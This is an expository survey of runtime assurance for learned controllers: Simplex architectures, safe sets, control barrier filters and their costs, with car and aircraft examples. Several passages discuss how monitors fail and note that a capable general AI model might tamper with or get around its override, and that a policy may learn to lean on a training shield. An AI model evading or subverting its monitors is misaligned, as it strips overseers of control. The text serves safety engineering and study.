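# External override monitors and internalised safety in learned AI systems

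## Safety around a learned system and safety inside it

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or experience, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. Engineers can try to keep a learned system from doing harm by adding an external override, a separate mechanism that steps in when danger is near. They can also internalise safety by changing what the system has learned, so that it avoids danger unaided. Most real systems combine the two. How far to trust each is disputed, especially for AI systems that may be capable enough to get around an override.

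Suppose a car's driving software learned by practice on open roads, where driving fast was rewarded. The car is now heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour, and the software is keeping the throttle open. The brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop.

One remedy is an emergency brake. A small separate program compares the distance to the wall with the stopping distance many times a second, and applies full braking while slightly more than 25 metres remain. The learned software may keep commanding throttle, but the command no longer reaches the engine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example, noting that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The brake therefore has to act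 while the car is still in the safe set, meaning the states from which some available sequence of actions avoids harm from then on.

The other remedy is to retrain the software with a heavy penalty for collisions until it slows down by itself. The road car then needs no second program, and it may well brake earlier and more gently than the emergency brake would. But its makers have to ask what it will do in front of walls unlike those in training, such as a mirrored wall or one in fog. This is less of a concern with the emergency brake, which needs its distance sensor to detect the wall. The retrained software depends on its sensors and on everything else it has learned.

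### Basic terms

A system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) write it as a function π from the state x of the system and its surroundings to a control input u, such as a steering angle. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. The designers specify a reward, a number that the learner receives after each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. If collisions don't reduce the reward, training does not adjust the policy to avoid them. Deployment is the period of real use after training.

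A large language model is also a policy, with the text so far as its observation and the next stretch of text as its action. In a language-model agent, a surrounding program carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, observe that people use such agents for almost anything a person does at a computer, and that correctness is hard to specify and check for much of this work. A general model is one that handles open-ended tasks like these instead of one fixed control problem.

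Evidence that a policy is safe can come from testing or from verification. Testing runs the system on a sample of cases. Verification determines whether the system meets its requirements, and its strongest form is a proof that covers every state in a mathematical model of the system. The difference matters most for rare disasters. Hobbs and colleagues explain that commercial aviation requires safety against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure is that rare takes about three billion hours without one. A proof doesn't require those hours, but it holds only as far as the mathematical model matches the real machine. It also doesn't establish that the requirement was the right one. For example, a brake proven to stop a car from hitting walls may still let it drive off a cliff. Engineers treat whether the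 requirement is right as a separate question, called validation.

Hobbs and colleagues note that controllers built from deep neural networks are often too complex for a proof. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) shows a way around this with a sorting task. Suppose a programmer can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The fast program gets the list first, inside an enclosure that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter any. A simple check then tests whether the output is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a human could replace the fast program without invalidating the proof.

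This arrangement has the same parts as every override. The check and the timer form the monitor, which judges whether the untrusted component's work is acceptable. The slow program is the fallback controller, the trusted and usually simpler component that acts when the monitor rejects that work. A switching rule decides when control passes to the fallback and when it returns. Runtime assurance is the engineering practice of securing an unverified controller in this way while it runs. Physical control is harder than sorting in one respect, because a monitor often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the fallback could recover from the state the command would produce. It rejects the command if recovery might be impossible and otherwise accepts it.

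### Telling the two apart

An override is a mechanism outside the policy that replaces or alters the policy's action before it takes effect. Some overrides take control completely, and others only adjust the action slightly. An override that changes the action as little as safety requires is called a safety filter. Internalised safety is safe behaviour that the policy produces itself, with no override active.

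We can test whether a system's safety comes from the override or from the policy by switching the override off and putting the unchanged policy in the same situations again. Let h(π) be the rate at which the policy π causes a particular harm on its own, and h(φ∘π) the rate with the override φ in place. Internalised safety means that h(π) is low. The override contributes the difference, h(π) − h(φ∘π). If a driving policy would hit the wall in one approach out of a hundred on its own, but does so in one out of a million with the emergency brake on, nearly all its safety comes from the brake. Both rates are specific to one hazard and one range of situations, so a policy with a high degree of internalised safety around walls may have none around cyclists.

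A long accident-free record with the brake active is evidence about h(φ∘π) but may be almost no evidence about h(π), because the brake has kept the policy out of the states in which it would have failed. To tell whether the policy is safe or the brake prevented its failures, someone has to log what the policy was about to do at each intervention or run it in simulation without the brake.

Filters used only in training are the first difficult case for the definitions. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches to safe reinforcement learning, which are changing the objective to reduce risk and putting a runtime-assurance mechanism, often called a shield, around the learner. During training, the shield is an override. Once the developers remove it, any safety that remains is internalised, however it was acquired, but there may be none. If the brake prevented every collision during training,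 the learner never experienced one or its penalty, and it may have learned to drive at walls and rely on the brake to stop. A policy is dependent if it is safe or successful only while its training override is active. Later sections discuss how training with a filter produces or prevents this dependence.

When a language model trained to refuse dangerous requests refuses one, the user may think an external monitor stepped in, but the refusal is the policy's own action and so counts as internalised safety. Bloomfield and Rushby have little confidence in this kind of safety. They argue that everything a language model produces is a "hallucination" in the same sense, and that further training merely suppresses the harmful and useless ones. In their view, this suppression is bound to be imperfect because the defects are individually rare and enormously numerous, so such systems need external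 checking before anyone can vouch for them. The premise seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Rare, scattered defects rule out a guarantee that the model never fails, but h(π) may still be low, and whether a low rate is enough depends on how much harm a single failure would do. External checking is also difficult here, as they acknowledge, because a checker for open-ended work will probably have to be another AI system.

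Some services use a classifier to pass risky requests to a weaker model. This is an override in which the classifier is the monitor and the weaker model is an unusual fallback. The weaker model's answer replaces the stronger model's, even if the stronger model never began to write one. With the classifier off, the stronger model answers. Unlike in Sha's sorting system, nobody has verified the fallback. It is safe because it has too little knowledge to be dangerous, or because it was trained to refuse. In the second case, the override depends on the weaker model's internalised safety.

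The last difficulty is a classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output. Whether it serves as an override or helps internalise safety depends on how developers use its alarm, not on where it takes its readings. If the alarm blocks an answer, the classifier is the monitor of an override, because switching it off lets the answer through. But if developers use the same alarm as a penalty during training, they can delete the classifier and the changed behaviour stays, so that behaviour is internalised. A classifier fitted to one network's activations has to be checked again each time the network is retrained. It therefore lacks what Hobbs and colleagues count among the main attractions of runtime assurance, that engineers can replace the primary controller without verifying the safeguard again because the safeguard doesn't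 depend on how the controller works.

### Origins

The engineering tradition goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which was first meant to ease factories' fear of new software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, noted that when redundant computers vote, upgrading a minority of them has no effect, while upgrading a majority lets one bug bring down the plant. Simplex let the new software run while a trusted safety controller monitored it. In the demonstration, audience members rewrote the program that balanced an inverted pendulum, adding any bugs they liked, and control never got worse. Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" turned this into a general principle, which Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes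 as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Part of the argument concerns how to divide limited development effort. In the simple model that Foo reproduces in slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a program of complexity C that received development effort E survives a fixed period with probability exp(−C/E), leaving out constants. With C = 1 and E = 10, that is 90%. Splitting the same effort among three independently failing versions that vote lowers the figure to 83%. Reliability comes from a simple core that can handle the critical functions, not from diversity alone. The slides already list neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that such a core makes usable. Sha's own main example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the limits that a second controller, based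 on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division, though he started from a very different worry. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) devotes a chapter to the control problem, which Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, presents as a problem for the engineers who build a superintelligence or its precursor. Capability control restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection, as EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines it, influences what the AI wants to do. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* lists the main forms of capability control: boxing (cutting down the AI's contact with the world), incentives, stunting (limiting its abilities or information) and tripwires, which shut it down if it crosses a boundary. Motivation selection includes writing goals or rules down directly, and enhancing a system whose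 motives are already acceptable. These categories match override and internalised safety only loosely. A tripwire is a monitor whose fallback is to shut the system down. But a model stunted by leaving dangerous material out of its training has no outside mechanism to switch off, so its safety is internalised even though Bostrom classes stunting as capability control. Incentives fit neither side well, since they influence the AI's choices from outside without replacing any action. According to a summary published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom holds that either kind of method has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

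### The question

Sha and Bostrom had very different systems in mind, and much of the disagreement about overrides comes from applying conclusions about one to the other. According to Sha, an architecture like Simplex has to guarantee that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one runs in time and works correctly when called on. In 1995 the protection already covered malicious attempts, provided that they stayed within one of three computers. Unlike faulty flight software, a capable general model with access to the machines it runs on might look for a way into the other two.

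Whether an override is safe therefore depends on the hazard, the system and the policy's capability. Hsu and colleagues similarly treat a safety guarantee as a statement of the conditions under which a particular system avoids a specified class of failures. A monitor can measure the distance to a wall far more easily than the harm in a piece of advice. The available fallbacks depend on the system, since a car can usually brake to a halt but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The policy's capability affects what it can do to its monitor and how well anyone can predict its behaviour in situations that training never covered. Two questions need answers for each hazard, system and level of capability. The first is whether a monitor can recognise danger early enough to pass control to a fallback that is safe from there, with the policy unable to interfere. The second is whether developers can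 bring h(π) itself low enough and have good grounds for believing that they have.

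## How a verified override works

To verify an override, its designers prove that the system it protects never reaches a specified harm, whatever the policy does. The proof is short and doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it applies even to a policy nobody can analyse. It relies on a region of states that the fallback controller can keep the system in indefinitely, and on a monitor that blocks any action leading out of that region.

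### The constraint set and the safe set

Designers start from the constraint set C, which contains every state in which the harm is not happening now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. C then contains every combination of positions and velocities in which the two aircraft are at least 30 metres apart. A wingman 31 metres away and closing fast is still in C, even if no turn or climb can stop it from coming within 30 metres.

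The safe set S excludes such states. It lies inside C, and from each of its states some available control keeps the system in S from then on. Control theorists call a set with this second property control invariant. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines safety this way. The definition refers back to S because every state the system reaches must also have a control that keeps it safe, so avoiding harm for the next second is not enough.

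Suppose a car that can brake at b = 5 m/s² is 50 metres from a wall. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so the car is in the safe set at distance d from the wall as long as v² ≤ 2bd. At 50 metres, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 5 × 50), or about 22.4 m/s.

Nagumo's theorem lets us check that a set is invariant by looking only at its boundary, instead of following every possible future from every state in it. As Wang and colleagues state it, a closed set is control invariant exactly when, at each boundary point, some available control moves the system along the boundary or back inside. For the car, let h(d, v) = 2bd − v², so that S is the region where h ≥ 0. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at the acceleration u, so h changes at the rate −2v(b + u). On the boundary, full braking (u = −b) makes this rate zero, and the car stays on the boundary until it stops just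 touching the wall. Any weaker braking makes the rate negative, and the car leaves S.

Hsu and colleagues point out that finding some safe set is usually easy. A robot standing still in an empty spot is in one, and can stay there by not moving. It is harder to find a safe set large enough for the robot to do its work. The set's size also depends on the controller. If the car's fallback braked at only 3 m/s² for passenger comfort, the highest speed from which it could stop within 50 metres would fall to 17.3 m/s. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel.

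### The switching rule and the proof

Digital controllers work in cycles, many per second. In each cycle the policy proposes an action u in the current state x, and the monitor uses a model F of the system to compute the next state, F(x, u). In the basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues give, the switching rule is:

- if F(x, u) is in S, carry out u;
- otherwise, carry out the fallback controller's action instead.

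The rule checks one cycle ahead because once the car has left S, the fallback can no longer stop it.

The proof is by induction on the cycles. Suppose a cycle starts with the system in S. If the monitor accepts the policy's action, the next state is in S, because the monitor has just checked that it will be. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts, and the next state is again in S, because the designers have proved that the fallback keeps the system in S from every state there. Either way, the next cycle starts in S, so a system that starts in S never leaves it. Since S lies inside C, the harm never happens.

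This argument holds for any policy, whether it is a well-trained network or a random-number generator. Hsu and colleagues prove the same result for a broad class of safety filters, and note that the fallback may never have to act. The filter only has to preserve the option of using it.

The check has to be right for every action the policy might try, so a low error rate per action is not enough. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that wrongly accepts each dangerous action with probability 5%. If the policy proposes another dangerous action after each rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% after fifty. The policy needn't be hostile for this to happen, since many planners routinely retry.

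To fix this, they have the monitor work out the whole set of acceptable actions before the policy chooses, and accept only members of that set. Let αₜ bound the probability that the set at step t contains any dangerous action, and let η bound the probability that the design-time argument for the fallback fails. The probability of harm over the whole run is at most Σαₜ + η. This holds for every policy, even if someone replaces it midway with one built to cause harm. The car's monitor already works this way. It accepts exactly those accelerations that keep h at or above zero, so the policy gains nothing by retrying.

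But the sum grows with time. At ten cycles per second, an αₜ of one in a million gives a bound of 3.6% per hour, far above what aviation standards allow. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor whose calculation is deterministic once it has an estimate of the state. All the statistical risk then lies in that estimate, and designers can bound its error over the whole run at once.

### Delay and a wrong model

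So far the brake has acted instantly. If braking instead starts half a second after the last check, and the car holds its speed until then, it travels v/2 metres before it begins to slow. The safe set therefore shrinks to the states with v/2 + v²/10 ≤ d. At 50 metres, the highest safe speed drops from 22.4 to 20 m/s.

Even that is too generous if the policy can keep accelerating during the half second. Slagel, White and colleagues allowed for this in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, where they proved a braking override safe with PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. They assumed only an upper bound on the policy's acceleration and had the monitor check the car at intervals. They found how long those intervals could be by working on the proof.

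Their general rule splits the proof that a whole system is safe into three smaller proofs. The first shows that the system starts in a safe state that either passes the monitor's check or lets the fallback take over. The second shows that the policy cannot cause harm between two checks, and that whenever a check fails, the system is still in a state the fallback can handle. The third shows that from any such state, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs. Only the second proof involves the policy, and it requires only a limit on how much the policy can do between checks.

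A delay that the designers know about means the car must drive somewhat slower, but an error in the model can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s². The monitor still calculates with 5 m/s² and permits 20 m/s at 50 metres from the wall. The car travels 10 metres during the delay and needs another 50 to stop, so it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 40), or about 8.9 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this car because it assumes braking at 5 m/s².

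The designers can plan for the wet road by assuming 4 m/s² throughout, and then the limit applies on dry days too.

| What the designers assume | Highest safe speed at 50 m |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s², no delay | 22.4 m/s |
| Brakes at 5 m/s², half-second delay at constant speed | 20.0 m/s |
| Brakes at 5 m/s², half-second delay while accelerating at 3 m/s² | 18.6 m/s |
| Brakes at 4 m/s², half-second delay at constant speed | 18.1 m/s |
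| Brakes at 4 m/s², half-second delay while accelerating at 3 m/s² | 16.7 m/s |

Hsu and colleagues call a guarantee robust if it covers every disturbance within stated bounds, as the guarantee in the last row does for braking between 4 and 5 m/s². A probabilistic guarantee allows a small probability of harm, even when the model is right. They consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but risky for cars, because the most dangerous events on the road are often so unlikely that a statistical assessment misses them.

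### Computing the safe set in advance or simulating the fallback

The car's safe set can be written in one line of algebra. For most machines nobody can write such a formula, so designers must either compute S before deployment or test individual states as they arise.

The most general way to compute S in advance is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest harmful state, counted as negative once harm has occurred. The value of a state is

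V(x) = the maximum, over all available controls, of the minimum of l along the resulting path.

The value V of a state is the closest the system will come to harm from that state under the best possible control. For the car, V = d − v²/(2b), so at 50 metres and 20 m/s the value is 10 metres. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, since a negative value means no control can avoid the harm. When there are disturbances such as wind, the calculation treats them as an opponent who always picks the worst case. The computer works backwards in time over a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion points, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

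Wang and colleagues apply the method to a car on a race track, using five variables (two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate). For larger systems, they recommend training a neural network to approximate V. But Hsu and colleagues warn that such a network has no guarantee when used as a monitor on its own. Designers who relied on one would again be trusting a learned system, now as the safeguard.

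The alternative is to simulate the fallback while the system runs. The designers then need only a small backup set B, in which the system is known to be safe indefinitely. Let φ(t; x) be the state the system would reach t seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. The monitor treats x as safe if φ(t; x) stays in C for all t up to some horizon T, and φ(T; x) is in B. For a car, B can be the states in which it stands still. If the fallback takes over at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the wall, the simulated car stops after four seconds, 10 metres short of the wall. An aeroplane can't stand still, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a clear area as its backup set. For a spacecraft, they suggest safe orbits.

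A simulation adapts to change more easily than a precomputed safe set. If a truck parks in front of the wall, the monitor can include it in the next cycle's simulation, whereas the safe set would need recomputing. But prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre. The monitor could also miss obstacles between the simulated points. If it tests the path of a car at 20 m/s every tenth of a second, the points are two metres apart, which is enough to miss a thin post unless the designers add a margin. The two methods can work together, since a larger precomputed backup set allows a shorter simulation.

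A fixed fallback restricts the policy to states from which the designers can show that the fallback would recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) loosens this restriction by letting a mobile robot switch among several fallback controllers and building the safe region for the current context at run time. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the region when the policy tries to leave it. In the paper's example, a variable has to stay between −3 and 8, but the initial proof covers the fallback only from −1 to 2. When the policy tries to move to 4, the monitor proves that the fallback would recover from there and extends the region. At 6 the fallback would fail, so the software searches for a short sequence of commands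 that leads back to the known region and adds it to the fallback. After one more such repair, the region reaches 8. The guarantee still holds because the software adds a state to the region only after proving that the fallback would recover from it.

### Switching, correcting and returning control

An override that switches fully to its fallback can alternate rapidly between the fallback and the policy at the edge of the safe set, which engineers call chatter. If the policy keeps the throttle open, the override brakes for one cycle, then returns control because the car is safe again, and the policy accelerates back to the edge. Hobbs and colleagues note that chatter can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant.

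One remedy is to latch the override, which delays the return of control to the policy. An unlatched override returns control as soon as the policy's action passes the check again, while a latched one keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition holds, such as the car's speed being 20% below the limit for its distance. Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Latching doesn't weaken the safety proof, because the fallback can keep the system in S indefinitely, but it leaves the policy in control for less of the time. Some release conditions might also never be met. Slagel and colleagues describe one way to ensure that control returns. The release condition must imply the monitor's own condition, and the fallback must be able to bring the release condition about and then maintain it.

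A different cure is to correct the policy's action only as far as necessary. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function h like the car's, which is at least zero exactly on the safe set and which the controls can always keep from falling too fast. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the drift of the system without control and g the effect of the control. In every cycle the filter then solves

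minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over the available u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first part keeps the action u as close as possible to the policy's proposal π(x). The constraint limits how fast h may fall. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all on its boundary. The problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably.

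For the car with α(h) = γh, the constraint becomes

u ≤ γ(10d − v²)/(2v) − 5.

Full braking satisfies this everywhere inside the safe set, so the problem always has a solution there. Suppose the policy wants to hold 20 m/s, and ignore delay. A switching override waits until the wall is 40 metres away and then brakes as hard as it can. With γ = 1 per second, the barrier filter starts to slow the car at 60 metres, very gently at first. A car that reached the 50-metre mark at 20 m/s would have to brake at 2.5 m/s², half its full braking. With γ = 2, the filter starts at 50 metres. A lower γ therefore makes the filter intervene earlier but gives a smoother ride. Hsu and colleagues' proof for digital controllers requires α(h) to be less than h divided by the length of a cycle, so γ has to stay below 10 for a tenth-second cycle.

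Using the distance to the wall as h would not work, because that distance changes at the rate −v, which the brakes cannot alter instantly. The filter would not correct anything until it was too late. If an unmodelled disturbance pushes the system out of S, the program may have no solution, and Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a fallback controller for that case.

Sources disagree about what causes chatter. Wang and colleagues attribute it to switching and describe barrier filters as smooth, whereas Jäger and colleagues attribute it to filters that optimise online. The car example supports Wang and colleagues as long as γ is moderate and the model is accurate. So does a simulation by Hobbs and colleagues in which a vehicle accelerated at full power towards an obstacle. The barrier filters eased off gradually and kept slightly further from the limit than the switching filters, which jumped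 between full acceleration and full braking.

A barrier filter is in daily use at the Robotarium, a laboratory where people anywhere can upload code to drive a swarm of small robots. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the operators pass the uploaded code's commands through the filter, which prevents collisions and otherwise follows the code as closely as possible. They don't verify the code itself because that would take far too long.

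### Doing without a verified fallback

Maderbacher and colleagues criticise designers who assume that their fallback controller is correct, because this loses every guarantee the architecture was meant to give. But verifying a good fallback may be impractical for systems with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues avoid this problem in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) by checking each plan the fallback produces instead of verifying the controller.

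In each cycle, the policy proposes one command, and the fallback controller adds the commands that would then bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if no state along the way is harmful and the system can repeat the last command forever without harm. An accepted sequence replaces the one in the monitor's memory, and the system carries out the policy's command. If the monitor rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the system carries out the next command of the stored sequence.

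For example, the car's stored sequence might be to brake to a halt and stay there. The policy now asks for full throttle, and a bug makes the fallback add even more. In simulation the car hits the wall, so the monitor discards the new sequence. The real car begins to brake as stored, which keeps it safe even though both controllers failed in the same cycle.

The proof is again by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the monitor only ever replaces it with another safe one. After the system carries out the first command of a safe sequence, the remaining commands are safe from the new state. So the system stays safe whatever either controller does, provided that it begins with a safe sequence and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A poor fallback reduces performance rather than safety, because the monitor will keep rejecting its plans and the car may stay parked much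 of the time. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy keeps full control when each of its commands leaves a way to recover, the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

Two simulations tested the design. In the first, twelve robots on a circle had to swap sides without coming closer than 1.7 units to each other. The monitor fell back on stored commands ten times, and all the robots arrived, never closer than 1.724 units. The second used F-16s, with neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft as the fallback. When three aircraft met and the networks ran without the monitor, two aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other, far inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the monitor and a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with the closest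 two 1,500.5 feet apart.

In one scenario with four aircraft, the new design was also less intrusive. The networks alone kept the aircraft safe, but 5,342 feet apart. With the monitor, they came within 1,600 feet of each other and flew much straighter paths.

These results show that the logic works when the model is accurate. The aircraft trials tested and carried out plans in the same kind of simulation, so they provide little evidence about gusts or sensor errors. Mehmood and colleagues added such errors to a version with seven robots, where the monitor must check all the positions a robot might reach. The check took about two milliseconds on a laptop. But the range of possible positions widened over the sequence of stored commands, because the commands don't react to what happens on the way. A long recovery in rough conditions may therefore be hard to approve.

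Black-Box Simplex still needs an accurate model and a correct monitor. The Neural Simplex Architecture, by contrast, retrains the policy during operation but keeps a verified fallback.

### What the guarantee depends on

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for a safety filter to come with a statement of the constraints it enforces, its assumptions about sensing and dynamics, and its deadlines. If the software implements the algorithm correctly, the guarantee holds under six conditions.

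1. **Someone can state the harm as a set of states.** "Less than 30 metres from the leader" is such a statement. Maderbacher and colleagues extend the idea to some requirements about time, such as reaching a certain state within ten seconds, by adding a clock to the state. The proof says nothing about harms that the designers left out.

2. **The monitor can observe the state.** Suppose fog makes a clear road and a wall look identical. A result by Wan and colleagues implies that an override that lets the car drive on along the clear road 90% of the time must also let it drive on towards the wall at least 90% of the time. More computing power does not help, but more cautious driving does. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that lets a robot move only if it can stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a filter sharing the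 policy's camera or map may fail together with the policy, because the same wrong picture misleads both.

3. **The designers know the dynamics within stated bounds.** The wet road broke this condition. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives a barrier filter a margin c for the gap between model and reality. The filter accepts an action only if the predicted next value of h, minus c, is still at least (1 − γ) times the present one, with γ here a number between 0 and 1. The margin protects the system as long as c is at least as large as the loss that the model error causes.

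4. **The override acts in time.** The half-second delay cost the car 2.4 m/s of permitted speed, and it was safe only because the designers had allowed for it. *Physical AI* cautions that a proof for continuous time doesn't automatically carry over to a controller that samples the state at intervals or responds late.

5. **A fallback works from every state it may inherit.** This includes the first one, since a car switched on at 25 m/s and 50 metres from the wall is beyond help. In Black-Box Simplex, the stored sequence takes the place of a fallback that works everywhere, but it too has to fit the state the system is actually in.

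6. **The policy cannot alter the override or get around it.** Wan and colleagues write this into their theorem as a rule that the policy has no other channel to the actuators. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running untrusted controllers on hardware of their own, so that a crash in one cannot take down the monitor. For a braking controller, which outputs a single number, this separation is fairly easy to arrange. It is much harder for a general model that can write and run code, and whether such models can meet the other five conditions is also in dispute.

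## What an override costs in performance

An override can meet all six of these conditions and still never let a car move. To judge fairly how much an override reduces performance, we should compare performance under the override with that of the best policy that always stays safe. The unprotected policy is a poor baseline, because part of its speed may come from risks that no safe driver could take.

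### Safe actions that the override blocks

Suppose a policy tries to overtake a lorry using the oncoming lane. The policy would complete the manoeuvre safely, but the monitor rejects the first step because the fallback controller can only brake, and stopping in the oncoming lane would be dangerous. Engineers call an override that wasn't needed for safety a nuisance intervention.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-state system to show that the performance loss can be total. The untrusted controller moves back and forth between a home state and a second state, and never reaches the third, harmful one. But the fallback would cause harm from the second state, so a monitor that requires a recoverable state never lets the untrusted controller act. The paper's other example shows that checking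 a fixed number of steps ahead for harm does not solve the problem, because the system may already be beyond recovery by the time the check detects harm.

In the first example, however, letting the untrusted controller run is safe only because we know it will return home. An override that relies on such knowledge of the controller no longer protects against every policy, so engineers would have to check it again after each retraining. A better fallback gives the policy more freedom without this drawback, as harder braking did for the car.

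Miller and colleagues accept the drawback and train the switching rule itself by reinforcement learning. The rule earns a reward for each step in which the untrusted controller is in charge, and a penalty for harm of

r_max / (βⁿ(1 − β)).

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of states, and β is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rewards in a run add up to at most r_max/(1 − β). If a rule that depends only on the current state ever leads to harm, it does so in fewer than n steps, so the penalty exceeds this maximum even after discounting. An optimal rule whose total is zero or more must therefore be safe.

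The experiments used the length of a run in place of n. With β = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is almost 1,500 times the reward for one step. The rule was a neural network, and nothing guarantees that training found the optimum, so the evidence for its safety comes from tests. In each scenario, one or more followers had to stay close behind a leader without hitting it. The tests compared the network with a reachability rule, which computes all the states the untrusted controller might reach within some time and switches if any of them is forbidden. The table gives the share of time the untrusted controller was in control, averaged over 100 randomised runs.

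| Scenario | Reachability rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Leader driving in circles | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| Leader driving in circles, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft among ground obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Neither rule allowed a collision in these runs. The learned rule used the untrusted controller much more than the reachability rule did in three scenarios and less in the other two, where training evidently failed to find the best rule. Outside cruise control, the reachability rule checked for harm ahead but not for recoverability, so its figures also come without a guarantee.

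The share of time that the untrusted controller is in use is also an imperfect measure of performance. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the cruise-control rule for staying near its target position instead, it used the untrusted controller only 5.6% of the time, but the follower stayed slightly closer to the leader on average (11.6 units instead of 12.3). The untrusted controller was a crude one that always accelerated or braked as hard as it could, so using it less did not hurt performance.

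Margins for delay and model error also block safe actions. At 50 metres from the wall, they lower the car's permitted speed by 5.7 m/s. Every safe driver would need part of that reduction, because the brakes take half a second to respond. But 3.3 m/s of it allows for the possibility that the policy might accelerate in the meantime or that the road might be wet. A driver who knew that the road was dry and kept a steady speed could safely drive that much faster.

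### Computing time

A monitor that models the world more exactly can block fewer safe actions, but it usually takes longer to compute its decision. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) presents a filter that keeps simulated model cars inside road boundaries of any shape. The filter covers each car's 16 cm by 8 cm outline with circles. A single circle would need a diameter of 17.9 cm, wider than the 15 cm lanes on three of the four maps. Three circles need only 9.6 cm each, and five need 8.6 cm. But every circle adds one constraint for each side of the road, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of circles.

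The final filter used three circles and took up to 25 milliseconds per step, while the policy took less than one. The filter prevented every collision by a deliberately undertrained policy, which averaged between 7 and 29 collisions per half-minute run without it, depending on the map.

Computing time can grow quickly with the size of the system. The reachability rule that Miller and colleagues tested took 5 to 11 milliseconds per decision in cruise control, but 876 milliseconds for the four followers. A car at 20 m/s travels 17.5 metres in that time, so a slow monitor needs a larger safety margin, which makes it block more safe actions. Miller and colleagues' learned rule took only about 6 milliseconds for the four followers, because it just ran a small network.

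### Chatter

An override can also reduce performance through the way it interacts with the policy. The simplest case is chatter, in which the policy repeatedly heads for the safety boundary and the override repeatedly corrects it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) measured chatter on a small Crazyflie drone with a predictive filter in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. In each cycle, such a filter plans a short sequence of commands that ends in a safe state, and carries out the first one. It chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the policy's. Because it compares only this first command, it may let the drone fly almost up to the boundary and then correct hard.

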